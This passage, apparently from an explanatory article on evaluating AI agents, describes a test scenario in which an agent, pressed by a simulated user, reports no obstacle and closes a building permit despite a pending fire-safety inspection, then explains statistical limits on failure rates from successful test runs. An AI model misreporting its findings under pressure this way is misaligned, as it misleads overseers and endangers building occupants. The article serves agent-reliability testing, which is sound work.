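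In one of these, an agent helped to close building permits. According to a summary, a building had passed every inspection, but the agent checked the source records and saw that it still needed a new fire-safety inspection. After a simulated user pressed it to keep things moving, the agent reported that it had found no obstacle and closed the permit. A tool that blocked the closure of permits with open inspections would have prevented this, whereas a rule requiring the agent to consult the source would not have, because the agent did consult it.

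These percentages don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Jia and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures. Most runs allowed at most four turns, so problems that build up over a long job might not appear. GPT-5.4 helped to write the scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge, so its blind spots could affect several parts of the test at once. Other models and human reviewers checked the judgements.

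Successful tests can also put a limit on how often an agent fails. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no failures in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
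|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*N*. The limit covers how often failures happen, not how severe they are, so the same 300 successful runs may be enough for an agent that restarts servers and far too few for one that deletes them. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that deletes 500 servers a year would make about five wrong deletions.

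The runs must be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Repeating one request with one row 300 times shows how the agent handles that request and row, but almost nothing about others. For example, 300 tests with Hu and Ramachandran's plainly outdated note would have given a limit of 1% for their largest model, even though that model nearly always followed a more plausible version of the note.

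Even a rare untested condition can make the limit misleading. Suppose 5% of the shop's rows carry a recent date although nobody has checked the server. If the agent fails on all of these rows, its real failure rate is at least 5%, however many tests it has passed on other rows.

The shop can reduce this problem by testing each important condition separately. Six cues that make bad information convincing, each with an easy and a hard version, give 64 combinations. Getting a limit of 1% for every combination would take a total of 19,200 runs without a failure. If that is too many runs, the shop could start with the combinations that could lead to a deletion. It would also have to repeat the tests after changing the model, the tools or the instructions, because the earlier results apply to an agent it no longer uses.
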